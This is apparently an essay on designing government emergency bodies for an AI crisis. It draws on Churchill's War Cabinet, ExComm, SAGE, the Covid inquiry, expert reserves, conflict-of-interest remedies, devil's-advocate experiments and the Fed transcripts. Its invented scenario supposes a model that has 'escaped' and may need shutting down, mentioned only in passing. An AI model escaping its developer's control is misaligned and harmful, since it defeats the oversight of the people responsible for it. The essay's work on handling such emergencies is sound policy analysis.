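Churchill inherited a War Cabinet of eight and cut it to five. Over three days in late May 1940, the five argued about whether to explore peace terms with Hitler through Italy. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to find out what the terms might be, and the group was small enough for him to press the point at meeting after meeting. On the third afternoon, Churchill spoke to about 25 ministers outside the War Cabinet, and their enthusiasm for fighting on helped him end the argument. They heard the case only from Churchill, so their support was a poor test of the decision. But a small group can consult more widely without adding members.

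Margaret Thatcher's Falklands group also had five ministers. Harold Macmillan, a former prime minister, advised her to keep the Treasury out so that cost would not limit military decisions, and the chancellor was not a member. An AI body might leave out the department that promotes the AI industry for a similar reason, although somebody would still have to estimate what a shutdown would cost.

ExComm was larger, but on the evening of 27 October Kennedy took a smaller group of about nine into the Oval Office to agree on a secret message to the Soviet ambassador. The vice president was not among them. If a body is too big for its most sensitive business, the leader will probably form a smaller group inside it, and that group will have no written rules.

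Most members of all three groups were very senior, because they had to secure the support of a department or a party. Llewellyn Thompson ranked below most of the others on ExComm, but he had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, personally. An AI body will need a few people with firsthand knowledge like Thompson's, and they will be harder to find.

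### What experiments have found about size

In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students code-breaking puzzles to solve alone or in groups. Groups of three, four and five beat the best of the same number of people working alone, but pairs only matched the better of two individuals. Adding a fourth or fifth person to a group of three made no clear difference.

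Those puzzles had answers that anyone could check. In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan used a task closer to an emergency: students set interest rates for a simulated economy with noisy data. Groups of eight did only marginally better than groups of four.

Larger groups also talk differently. Nicolas Fay, Simon Garrod and Jean Carletta (2000) compared discussions among students in groups of five and ten. Members of the groups of five held something like a conversation and were influenced most by the people they had talked with. Members of the groups of ten listened to a series of speeches and were influenced most by whoever spoke most. In an AI emergency, the person who speaks most could easily be the developer's chief executive.

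Adding someone with relevant knowledge also doesn't guarantee that the others will hear it. In a 1989 experiment, Garold Stasser, Laurie Taylor and Coral Hanna gave some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member. The groups discussed 46% of the shared facts but only 18% of the unshared ones, and the gap was wider in groups of six than in groups of three.

All of these experiments used students, and none of the students had been awake for two nights, so they cannot establish an ideal number for a cabinet. They do suggest that a group gains little in judgement after the first few members. What it can still gain is knowledge. Suppose any senior official has a 10% chance of knowing some crucial fact, such as which hospitals depend on the developer's model. The chance that at least one member knows it is:

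- 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% for a group of five
- 1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 75% for a group of thirteen

The larger group is much better informed, if the person who knows speaks up. But it takes longer to assemble and hear from everyone, and it still has a one in four chance of missing the fact. A group of five that can telephone the right official in the health department would do better than either group. So the deciding group can be small, perhaps five to seven people, if someone has drawn up a good list of people to call.

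The decisions a body has to make should determine how senior its members are. In the Friday case, it would need whoever holds the legal power to isolate servers and someone responsible for the hospitals. A more senior minister with neither role would mostly lengthen the discussion.

### How SAGE gives advice

SAGE is the most developed British arrangement for having scientists advise in an emergency without making the decisions. It has no permanent membership. The Cabinet Office normally has it convened to support COBR, but it can also meet as a precaution. It first discussed Covid on 22 January 2020, two days before ministers met in COBR.

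The government's chief scientific adviser chairs SAGE and chooses the participants to suit the emergency. During Covid, Patrick Vallance held that post and co-chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. Smaller specialist groups, in fields such as modelling and behaviour, wrote papers for SAGE to discuss. The secretariat then summarised what the participants agreed on and how confident they were. Vallance and Whitty took the advice to ministers, who were supposed to weigh it against the economic and social effects.

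The chair picks the experts, leads the discussion and explains the result to ministers, which gives that person a lot of influence. Publishing the advice is one check on this, because outside scientists can then criticise it more easily, but in 2020 the government published it late. It released some of the scientific papers on 20 March, a list of participants on 4 May and the first large set of minutes on 29 May, more than two months after the first lockdown began.

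### What the Covid inquiry found

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024 on preparation for the pandemic, found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options and did not challenge the advice enough. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views. The inquiry recommended bringing in people from outside government to test plans and assumptions.

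Its second report, in November 2025, was more favourable to SAGE. It judged that SAGE had given high-quality advice very quickly, but that the advice was less useful than it could have been because ministers had not stated clear objectives. Scientists can estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but they cannot judge whether it is worthwhile without knowing what the government is trying to achieve. Ministers often said they were "following the science", which made it sound as if the scientists had chosen the policy.

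AI experts would have the same difficulty on Saturday evening. If ministers ask whether the commercial models are safe, an honest engineer can only say that nobody is sure. Ministers would get a more useful answer by asking which restriction would most reduce the chance of another escape while keeping the hospitals' emergency departments running.

The inquiry also wanted the government to keep a register of openly recruited experts and to publish technical advice promptly. A register for AI would need hospital managers, network engineers and economists as well as people who train models. Outside experts would find it harder to challenge official advice than they did during Covid. Any epidemiologist could study the published case numbers, but checking a claim about an unreleased model requires access to it.

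### Why capture is harder to avoid in AI

Most of the scientists who advised on Covid worked for universities, hospitals or public agencies. By contrast, CNAS found in 2025 that technical knowledge of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies.

Those companies' employees often have a large financial stake in whether a model is shut down. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of a government programme for recruiting technologists, explains that technology workers often receive shares or options that become theirs only over several years. Suppose an engineer advising ministers is waiting for shares worth $4 million, and a shutdown would cut the company's value by 10%. The engineer would lose $400,000 if ministers ordered the shutdown, and couldn't remove the conflict of interest by selling the shares because the engineer would not own them yet.

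Excluding people who work for the developer would not remove every conflict of interest. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so their engineers might also have a stake in an emergency there. Former employees may still own shares. Academics may depend on a company for research money or computing power, and government experts may hope to work for one later.

Experts' past work can also bias them in ways that financial disclosure would not reveal. An engineer who has spent years making a model safe may find it hard to believe that it has escaped, and a researcher who has spent years warning of an escape may believe it too quickly.

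### The planned reserve of AI experts

The United States is trying to make up for its shortage of experts by borrowing them. On 1 December 2026, the federal Office of Personnel Management briefly published a draft recruitment website for an on-call reserve of AI specialists. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots and was the first to report it. An agency spokesperson told the newspaper that staff had published the page by mistake but that it reflected an order the president gave in the summer.

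According to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarises the Sun's report, volunteers would keep their private-sector jobs and advise the Defense Department during emergencies, for example on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances. They would probably become special government employees, a temporary status that allows outside jobs.

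President Trump issued the order behind the website, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It gave the personnel agency 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The agency must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security and consult many other officials. The order does not set the reserve's size, define the emergency that would activate it or provide rules on conflicts of interest.

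The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reads the order as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI talent it would need in a crisis (*America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*). That seems right, and a reserve is a sensible response, because no government can keep a specialist in every model on standby full-time.

The draft's main conflict rule was that volunteers would never advise on matters tied to their own employers, and the agency was still working out the other conflict rules with federal ethics officials. The main rule would keep a developer's staff from judging their own company, but it would also exclude the people who knew most about the model. In the Friday case, the reserve could supply someone who knew how models of that kind usually behave, but the developer's engineers would still have to explain the logs.

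Critics doubted that part-time volunteers would be enough. Dan Meyer, a lawyer, told the Sun that this kind of arrangement "has been tried, and it has been difficult". Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a temporary "band aid" and argued that agencies need their own skilled staff to spot weak points. Dagens notes that the government had recently lost many such people, including more than a thousand from its main cybersecurity agency.

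Special government employees also have a poor recent reputation because of DOGE, Elon Musk's 2025 cost-cutting effort. In a report on DOGE's staff, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that people with this status may have substantial financial interests that conflict with their duties. Officials also told GAO that their office had no plans to review the ethics programme of the unit that housed DOGE in the next four years, because the temporary organisation there had closed in July 2026. An emergency body that lasted 30 days could close before any such review, so someone would have to check its advisers' interests before they started.

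### The earlier National Defense Executive Reserve

The US government has had a similar idea since 1956, when President Eisenhower created the National Defense Executive Reserve to train business executives and other civilians to take senior government jobs in an emergency. It was modelled on the executives who joined the government during the two world wars, often for little or no pay, to organise industrial production (Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*).

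The reserve did not stay ready. GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) found that few agencies took part, most units did not train regularly, funding was minimal and the central list of members was inaccurate. By about 2023, the Congressional Research Service reported that no units were active. An inaccurate list would be a particular problem in AI, where people often change companies and each move can create a new conflict of interest.

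The old reserve's rules are still a useful draft for the new one. Under the Department of Defense's *National Defense Executive Reserve* (2021), members may only advise the full-time officials who make policy decisions. They must get a clearance before they join and disclose their finances before each appointment, but may keep drawing pay from their private employers while they serve. Members who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year count as special government employees.

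Calling up such a reserve can be slow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Defense Executive Reserve Guidance* (1994) proposed rules that would have required a department to give the president's national security adviser 72 hours' written notice before calling it up. If officials had sent that notice at six on Friday evening, the experts could not have started until six on Monday evening, when the invented example ends.

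A draft bill by a member of Congress, *To establish a National Defense Executive Reserve, and for other purposes* (Nunn, 2025), would have let only the president activate the reserve. Activation would also have required a declared national emergency and a public statement that it was necessary for national defence. These are good safeguards against misuse, but a public statement on Friday night could also alert a thief. An AI reserve could have two levels. A senior official could quietly call two or three experts for advice, while full activation would need the president.

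Nunn did include one provision that an AI reserve should copy, which protected members' jobs while they served. An engineer who told the government something unwelcome about the AI industry might need that protection. Interest in the old reserve has revived. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a more recent bill that would rebuild the reserve around people with "unique expertise", a term the bill does not define. *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)*, a page from the Department of War (the renamed defence department), invites senior civilian experts to express interest.

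### Remedies for conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the simplest remedy. If ministers know that an adviser owns shares in the developer, they can discount the advice, though they may not know by how much. But disclosure can also drive advisers away. In 2010 the Pentagon tightened its rules for "senior mentors", retired officers whom it paid for advice. Of 158 mentors, 80% had financial ties to defence contractors. The watchdog group POGO's *98 Percent of Former Military Officers Drop Out of Pentagon Program* reports that almost all the mentors left after the government required financial disclosure. The new rules also applied federal conflict-of-interest laws to them, so disclosure may not have been the only reason. Still, a government that first asks for disclosure during a crisis might lose the experts it needs.

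Recusal means that people stay out of decisions in which they have an interest. It works well when someone else can do the job. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2025) found that 12 senior officials with potential conflicts had resolved them by recusing themselves, selling the investments or resigning from outside posts. Of these remedies, only recusal is quick enough for a crisis that must be handled over a weekend, but it also deprives the group of the recused person's knowledge.

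A third approach lets conflicted experts speak but not decide. SAGE and the old Executive Reserve work this way, and it would suit the developer's engineers. They could explain the logs, answer questions and leave before the members discussed what to do. However, ministers who cannot read a log may simply accept the engineer's interpretation, which would effectively let the engineer make the decision.

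Ministers could reduce that risk by also hearing from an expert at a rival company, who might notice when the developer's explanation made no technical sense. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a US government plan to use rivals as a safeguard when buying AI. The government would bring in several competing suppliers so that it does not depend on one.

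But the rival would gain customers from a shutdown, and might learn the developer's secrets while advising on one. Agreement between the two experts would also be weaker evidence than it looked, because they might agree for a bad reason, such as both companies' opposition to giving the government power to shut models down. If they disagreed, ministers would at least know which claim to investigate.

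Cooperation between rivals could also raise problems under competition law. The Congressional Research Service says that American companies can, with the president's approval, make voluntary agreements for national defence that give them a legal defence against competition claims. At the time of its report, only two such agreements existed, both in shipping. AI companies would need to settle theirs before an emergency, because the process involves consultation.

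The most complete remedy is for the state to employ its own experts. The UK AI Security Institute's testers can judge a developer's claims without owning its shares. They already have clearances and working relationships with officials, whereas an ordinary American clearance takes two to six months or more, according to LawAI. Several of the institute's senior staff came from AI companies, which is partly why they are useful, but the government should therefore ask them about old shareholdings too.

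Permanent staff can have conflicts of interest too. In July 2026 an incident came from the institute's own test, and if that happened again, its experts would be advising on their employer's mistake. They also can't stay informed about a model that its developer hasn't let them examine. A government would therefore still want the developer's engineers as witnesses and a reservist from another company to check their account, with its own experts questioning both. None of the three groups would need a vote.

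Countries without such an institute would have to borrow experts from an ally. That is better than relying only on the developer, but if the ally was also the developer's home country, its experts might have reasons to play down the danger.

### Whether a legislator should sit

Two of the five members of Churchill's War Cabinet, Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood, led the Labour Party, which had been in opposition until that month. Their support helped Churchill to resist Halifax, and the decision to fight on had both main parties' backing. But Labour had joined a coalition government for the war, whereas an opposition leader who sat on an emergency body for three days would share the blame for its decisions and then have to return to criticising the government.

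Members of other parties have also attended COBR, as when the leaders of the Scottish and Welsh governments joined its Covid meetings in March 2020. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, sometimes announced measures before the prime minister did, which annoyed officials in London. In an AI crisis, an early announcement would do more damage if it warned someone holding a stolen model.

Including legislators does not necessarily make a group more cautious. Kennedy told congressional leaders about the missiles in Cuba only on 22 October 1962, about two hours before he announced the blockade on television. Two senior senators, Richard Russell and William Fulbright, argued for an invasion instead. In this case it was probably fortunate that their objections came too late to change Kennedy's decision.

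American law would make it hard to give a legislator a seat. The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, and in 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that even non-voting representatives of Congress could not sit on the Federal Election Commission. A duty to brief legislators is legally safer. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit the initial notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They can object but cannot stop the operation.

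A British government could go a little further and let one senior opposition member attend the meetings, read the papers and speak, but not vote. The observer would have to keep the discussion secret during the emergency and disclose any shares in AI companies, as the ministers should. When Parliament voted a week later on whether to extend a shutdown, at least one person outside the government would already know what the ministers had heard.

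## Whether assigned dissent improves decisions

An opposition observer would have good reason to disagree with ministers, but many emergency bodies will not include one. Colleagues who have worked together for years may agree too quickly. A common remedy is assigned dissent, a rule that gives a member, often called a devil's advocate, the job of arguing against the favoured option.

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known reason for assigning someone to dissent. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives properly. One of his main examples of this "groupthink" was President Kennedy's decision to back an invasion of Cuba in April 1961.

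The CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, had opposed the plan in memos to the president but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. Eighteen months later, many of the same people handled the missile crisis without starting a war. Janis thought they did better mainly because the president had changed how they discussed their options.

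### What ExComm did

On Friday 19 October 1962, while President Kennedy was away campaigning, ExComm's members met at the State Department and split into groups. One wrote the case for a blockade of Cuba and another the case for an air strike. The groups exchanged papers, criticised each other's work and then improved their own. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, partly so that members would speak freely and partly because a change to his schedule would have alerted the press. In Janis's account, the president also wanted his brother Robert and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, to act as general critics and question every department's arguments.

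The familiar story of Robert Kennedy as the voice of caution comes largely from his own memoir, *Thirteen Days*. Sorensen helped put the book together, according to American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), so both supposed critics shaped the record of what they did.

The historian Sheldon Stern was the first person outside ExComm to hear President Kennedy's secret tapes of the White House meetings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern describes Robert Kennedy as hawkish from the first day to the last. On the tape from 16 October, for example, Robert Kennedy argued that bombing the missile sites was too weak and that the United States should invade. Schlesinger later quoted his warning from that discussion, that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", as evidence that Robert Kennedy opposed an attack.

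The biggest disagreement came on 27 October, when Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Nearly all of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to refuse, but he secretly accepted the trade. Robert Kennedy led the opposition, according to another History News Network article, and Llewellyn Thompson, the group's expert on Khrushchev, was among its most persistent members.

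The rival papers may well have helped in the first week, when President Kennedy moved from favouring an air strike to choosing a blockade. But on the last weekend the most important dissenter was the president himself, who chaired the group and had not been assigned to dissent. Robert Kennedy's part suggests further difficulties with appointing a critic. A critic may push the group towards more drastic action. In the invented example, someone who attacked the Saturday restriction might want all the developer's models switched off. Others may also be reluctant to argue with a critic who is close to the leader. Stern found that only Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, openly challenged the president's brother.

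Comparing the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis cannot show that procedure made the difference, because other things had changed too. By October 1962 Kennedy had more experience, distrusted his military advisers more and had almost a week to think before the public knew about the missiles. In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer reviewed newly available evidence on the Bay of Pigs and concluded that political calculation explained Kennedy's decision better than groupthink did. Much of the other research on groupthink relied on ratings of past decisions by people who knew how those decisions had turned out, and the raters may have remembered more disagreement in the groups that succeeded.

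### Experiments with an assigned critic

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for groups of MBA students to analyse a business case. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members made a recommendation and the other half criticised it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also had to produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

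Both kinds of dissent led to better recommendations than consensus did. However, members of the consensus groups were happier with their group, accepted its decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. A committee left to choose its own procedure would therefore probably choose consensus.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) used new data to compare each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using either kind of dissent did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

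Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. De Dreu and Weingart's own meta-analysis covered team disagreement in general and found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. This is a correlation, and teams that are already failing may argue more, but it is a reason to confine an assigned critic to a few important decisions.

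It is unclear whether the critic should also have to offer a rival plan. In the 1986 experiment, the groups with rival plans did better at identifying the assumptions behind a decision. But *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in 25 groups and found the opposite. The devil's advocacy groups, which had a critic but no rival plan, produced better assumptions, though they took longer to finish their plans.

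### Sincere and assigned dissent

Organisations like devil's advocacy partly because they hope it will bring the benefits of disagreement without the ill feeling, as Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) observes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-played dissent could work as well as sincere dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing an assigned devil's advocate. Some groups knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, which either matched or contradicted the assigned position, and others did not.

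The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. Even a devil's advocate who really held the assigned view was less effective, perhaps because the others could treat the objections as part of the role. In an earlier study, Nemeth and colleagues had found that devil's advocacy mainly led people to think of more arguments for their original view. An emergency committee that heard a half-hearted critic might therefore become more confident in its original view without making a better decision.

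The clearest evidence on sincere dissent comes from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), in which students chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw all of the best candidate's bad points but only three of the good ones, and all of each other candidate's good points but only two of the bad ones. A group of three could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew.

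The students first chose a candidate privately. The researchers then formed groups according to those choices, so any disagreement was real.

| Members before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

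Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, because members who disagreed talked for longer and mentioned more of the facts. Groups with dissent spent about 26 minutes on the decision and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups without it. One group that already agreed mentioned no facts about the candidates. A single dissenter helped as much as three people who all disagreed with one another.

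The additional 11 minutes would be an acceptable delay before ordering the Saturday restriction. But about three-quarters of the groups in which everyone was wrong still chose badly, so dissent is a poor substitute for inviting someone who knows the answer.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel has tried assigned dissent for longer than most governments. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli military intelligence still thought war unlikely. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

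Fifty years later, the head of the unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports four warnings: in notes on 21 and 26 September 2023, at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th, and in a discussion with the head of military intelligence on the 27th. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. Hamas attacked on 7 October. This account relies on a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack.

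If the letter is accurate, the unit did its job and its notes went to decision-makers in the army and the government, so the warning did not fail for lack of access to them. Senior officials were too sure that Hamas was deterred. Intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that people dismissed contrary evidence or reinterpreted it to fit that belief.

The army had also cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and the unit had lost its relevance by October 2023, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). Only a handful of people still worked there, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. A permanent critic may be especially easy to ignore, because everyone expects the critic to disagree. Colleagues who had read years of contrary notes could not easily tell which one to take seriously.

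Nobody has published a count of the mistakes the unit prevented or the false warnings it gave, so we can't conclude that it was useless. The attack also had several causes, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center. Still, in the reported account, nobody had to answer the officer's notes. An emergency body could require the chair to state which of the critic's points were wrong and why.

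### AI models as dissenters

An AI model has no career to protect, so it could criticise a minister's plan when a junior official would keep quiet. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI critic in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using advice from a program that was often wrong. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, challenged either the program's advice or the majority's opinion. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, and in others it joined the discussion.

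Of these four versions, only the one that joined the discussion and challenged the program's advice significantly improved accuracy. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047), because testing four versions gives roughly a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one significant result even if none has any effect. Members of the groups with the most accurate version also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so satisfaction was again a poor guide to quality.

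*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of a junior official. The researchers put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told the juniors that their pay depended partly on the seniors. When an AI model raised its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied but felt no safer about disagreeing. In other groups, the junior could privately send the model an objection, which the model reworded and presented as its own. Juniors' sense of safety then fell from 4.25 to 3.17 on a seven-point scale. Across the experiment, groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether decisions improved.

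Two larger experiments used tasks like the pilot selection, with the facts divided among the members. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, studied 281 groups of five decision-makers. In some groups, an AI model encouraged everyone to speak and kept a list of pros and cons, but did not argue against the group. Members of these groups shared more information, but their decisions did not significantly improve.

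*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with 138 groups of three. A language model, which did not have the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The share of groups in which all three members chose correctly rose from 33% to 57%.

Córdova and colleagues did not test the model's three jobs separately, so their results do not show whether playing devil's advocate caused the improvement. The model in the 2025 experiment did not play devil's advocate, but the tasks, group sizes and AI models also differed between the two experiments. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Because a group counted as correct only if all three members were right, some of the improvement may have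 come from the model helping members agree once one of them had found the answer.

In an AI emergency, an AI critic would need to come from an uninvolved developer and run on machines that officials trusted. On the limited evidence so far, its most promising use is to challenge an AI summary or recommendation that the members might otherwise accept. A human critic should still be present in case the AI misses something or stops working.

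### Rules a charter could adopt

The easiest rule to write is that members take turns as critic. The experiments support having a critic, at least when the alternative is easy agreement, but they did not test rotation. The case for rotation rests on common sense. If everyone takes a turn, nobody becomes the person whose objections the others have learned to ignore. But the turn may fall to someone who knows nothing about the decision. In the Friday case, a health official would be a better critic of the Saturday restriction than whoever was next on the list.

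A written case against action has better support, because it resembles both the critiques in the 1986 experiment and ExComm's rival papers. The charter could require one before any irreversible order, such as deleting a model's weights. In a single page, it could give the best reason to think the order was a mistake and describe a reversible alternative. The chair would have to answer it before signing. No experiment supports the duty to answer, but it addresses what seems to have gone wrong in Israel. If there were no time to write a page, the critic could speak for two minutes instead.

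The case for a right to record dissent rests on existing practice. Appeal court judges often publish dissenting opinions, and the WHO's 2022 report on mpox set out both sides' reasons. A record would help reviewers see whether the group had heard an objection, though it might make some members more careful about what they said. It would do little to change the decision at hand unless members had to state their objections before the chair decided.

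Some experimental evidence supports having the chair speak last. In 1977 the psychologist Matie Flowers trained some group leaders to state their own view at the start, and others to hold it back and encourage discussion. Groups with the second kind of leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of holding back the leader's view from the effect of encouraging discussion. Kennedy's behaviour on 27 October suggests an exception when the chair alone favours an option, because the group needs to hear about it early enough to examine it properly.

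An emergency body should also look for sincere dissent before it assigns any. Before a major decision, each member could privately send the secretary a preferred option, which would take about a minute. If the answers differed, the chair would ask those in the minority to explain their reasons. If everyone chose the same option, the chair would appoint a critic, preferably the member who was least sure. The secretary should not read out everyone's choices at the start, because Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences before a discussion paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions.

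## Candour, records and review after the event

A right to record dissent is useful only if members still dissent when someone is taking notes. An official who would privately tell a minister that the Saturday restriction is a mistake may keep quiet if a newspaper could print the remark one day. But if nobody keeps a record, the next emergency body will have only the participants' memories to learn from.

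The best evidence on how a record changes a discussion comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote, and meets eight times a year. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing out nearly every word and filing the transcripts. Most members learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag, and members expected the same for future meetings.

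Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could now test this by comparing what members said before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

Votes alone would have revealed little of the members' disagreement. Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that members disagreed with short-term interest rate proposals about 30% of the time in discussion, but officially dissented only 7.5% of the time. For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member had spoken against Greenspan's proposal. After 1993, members were less likely to do so, even after adjusting for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

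As a check, Meade and Stasavage ran the same analysis on the votes. The Fed had always published these, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected them, and the analysis found no effect. However, dissenting votes were already so rare that they could not have fallen much. Members also became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour, which fits the idea that they had stopped voicing objections they were not prepared to vote for.

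A simple before-and-after comparison could also pick up other changes of the mid-1990s. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to separate these out. They used a computer program to sort the members' words into topics and studied two parts of each meeting separately. Members had weeks to prepare for the first part, in which they presented their reading of the economy. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The table gives the average change per member after October 1993 for the 19 members serving at the time.

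| | Economic presentations | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +45% |

Members seem to have come with longer prepared remarks and argued less. But the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, and if editors removed brief interruptions, that would account for some of the fall in statements.

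Hansen and colleagues then compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, which should largely cancel out anything that affected the whole committee, such as a recession or a new editing policy. Publication should affect newcomers most because they have more of their reputation to build, and it did. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer mentioned more numbers in both parts of the meeting and raised a wider range of topics in the presentations. In the policy debate, the newcomer asked far fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. A test using a made-up change in October 1990 found almost none of these differences.

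The fear of looking foolish can make people both prepare more and conform more. Before the meeting, a newcomer can guard against looking foolish by studying the data. Once the chairman has made a proposal, there is no time to study, and the safest response is to agree.

The evidence of conformity is weaker than the evidence of preparation. Newcomers became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan on a measure the researchers estimated from topics, but the effect was not significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded disagreements. Newcomers also became more influential, in that others, especially Greenspan, took up more of their topics. The three economists concluded that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. Neither study shows whether the Fed set interest rates better or worse as a result.

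Keeping records for others to read later would probably help an emergency body less, relative to the harm, than it helps the Fed. Nobody on the nine o'clock call on Friday has had weeks to prepare, so the fear of being read later cannot improve their preparation much, but it can still stop them from asking naive questions. The balance might be better by Monday, because members would have had time to read.

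Publication may also move disagreements out of the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that the Fed's members negotiate embarrassing disagreements beforehand or elsewhere. The seven governors, who work in the same buildings as the chair, dissented 204 times from 1957 to 1993 but only four times in the next twenty years. The presidents of the regional banks, who work elsewhere, dissented 72 times in those twenty years. Other things changed at the Fed over that period, so the transcripts may not be the reason. But one governor later recalled that Greenspan visited governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. An emergency body could easily do the same by following a recorded call with a shorter, unrecorded one.

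### Messages that disappeared

British ministers and officials conducted much of their debate about Covid on mobile phones. When the UK COVID-19 Inquiry asked for Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, technicians could not recover about 5,000 of them from the first half of 2020, when the government decided to lock down. Johnson denied deleting them. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, said he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages. Nicola Sturgeon had deleted hers, though she said anything important was in the Scottish government's official records. Scotland's national clinical director had told colleagues that deleting WhatsApp messages was a "pre-bed ritual", a remark he later called flippant.

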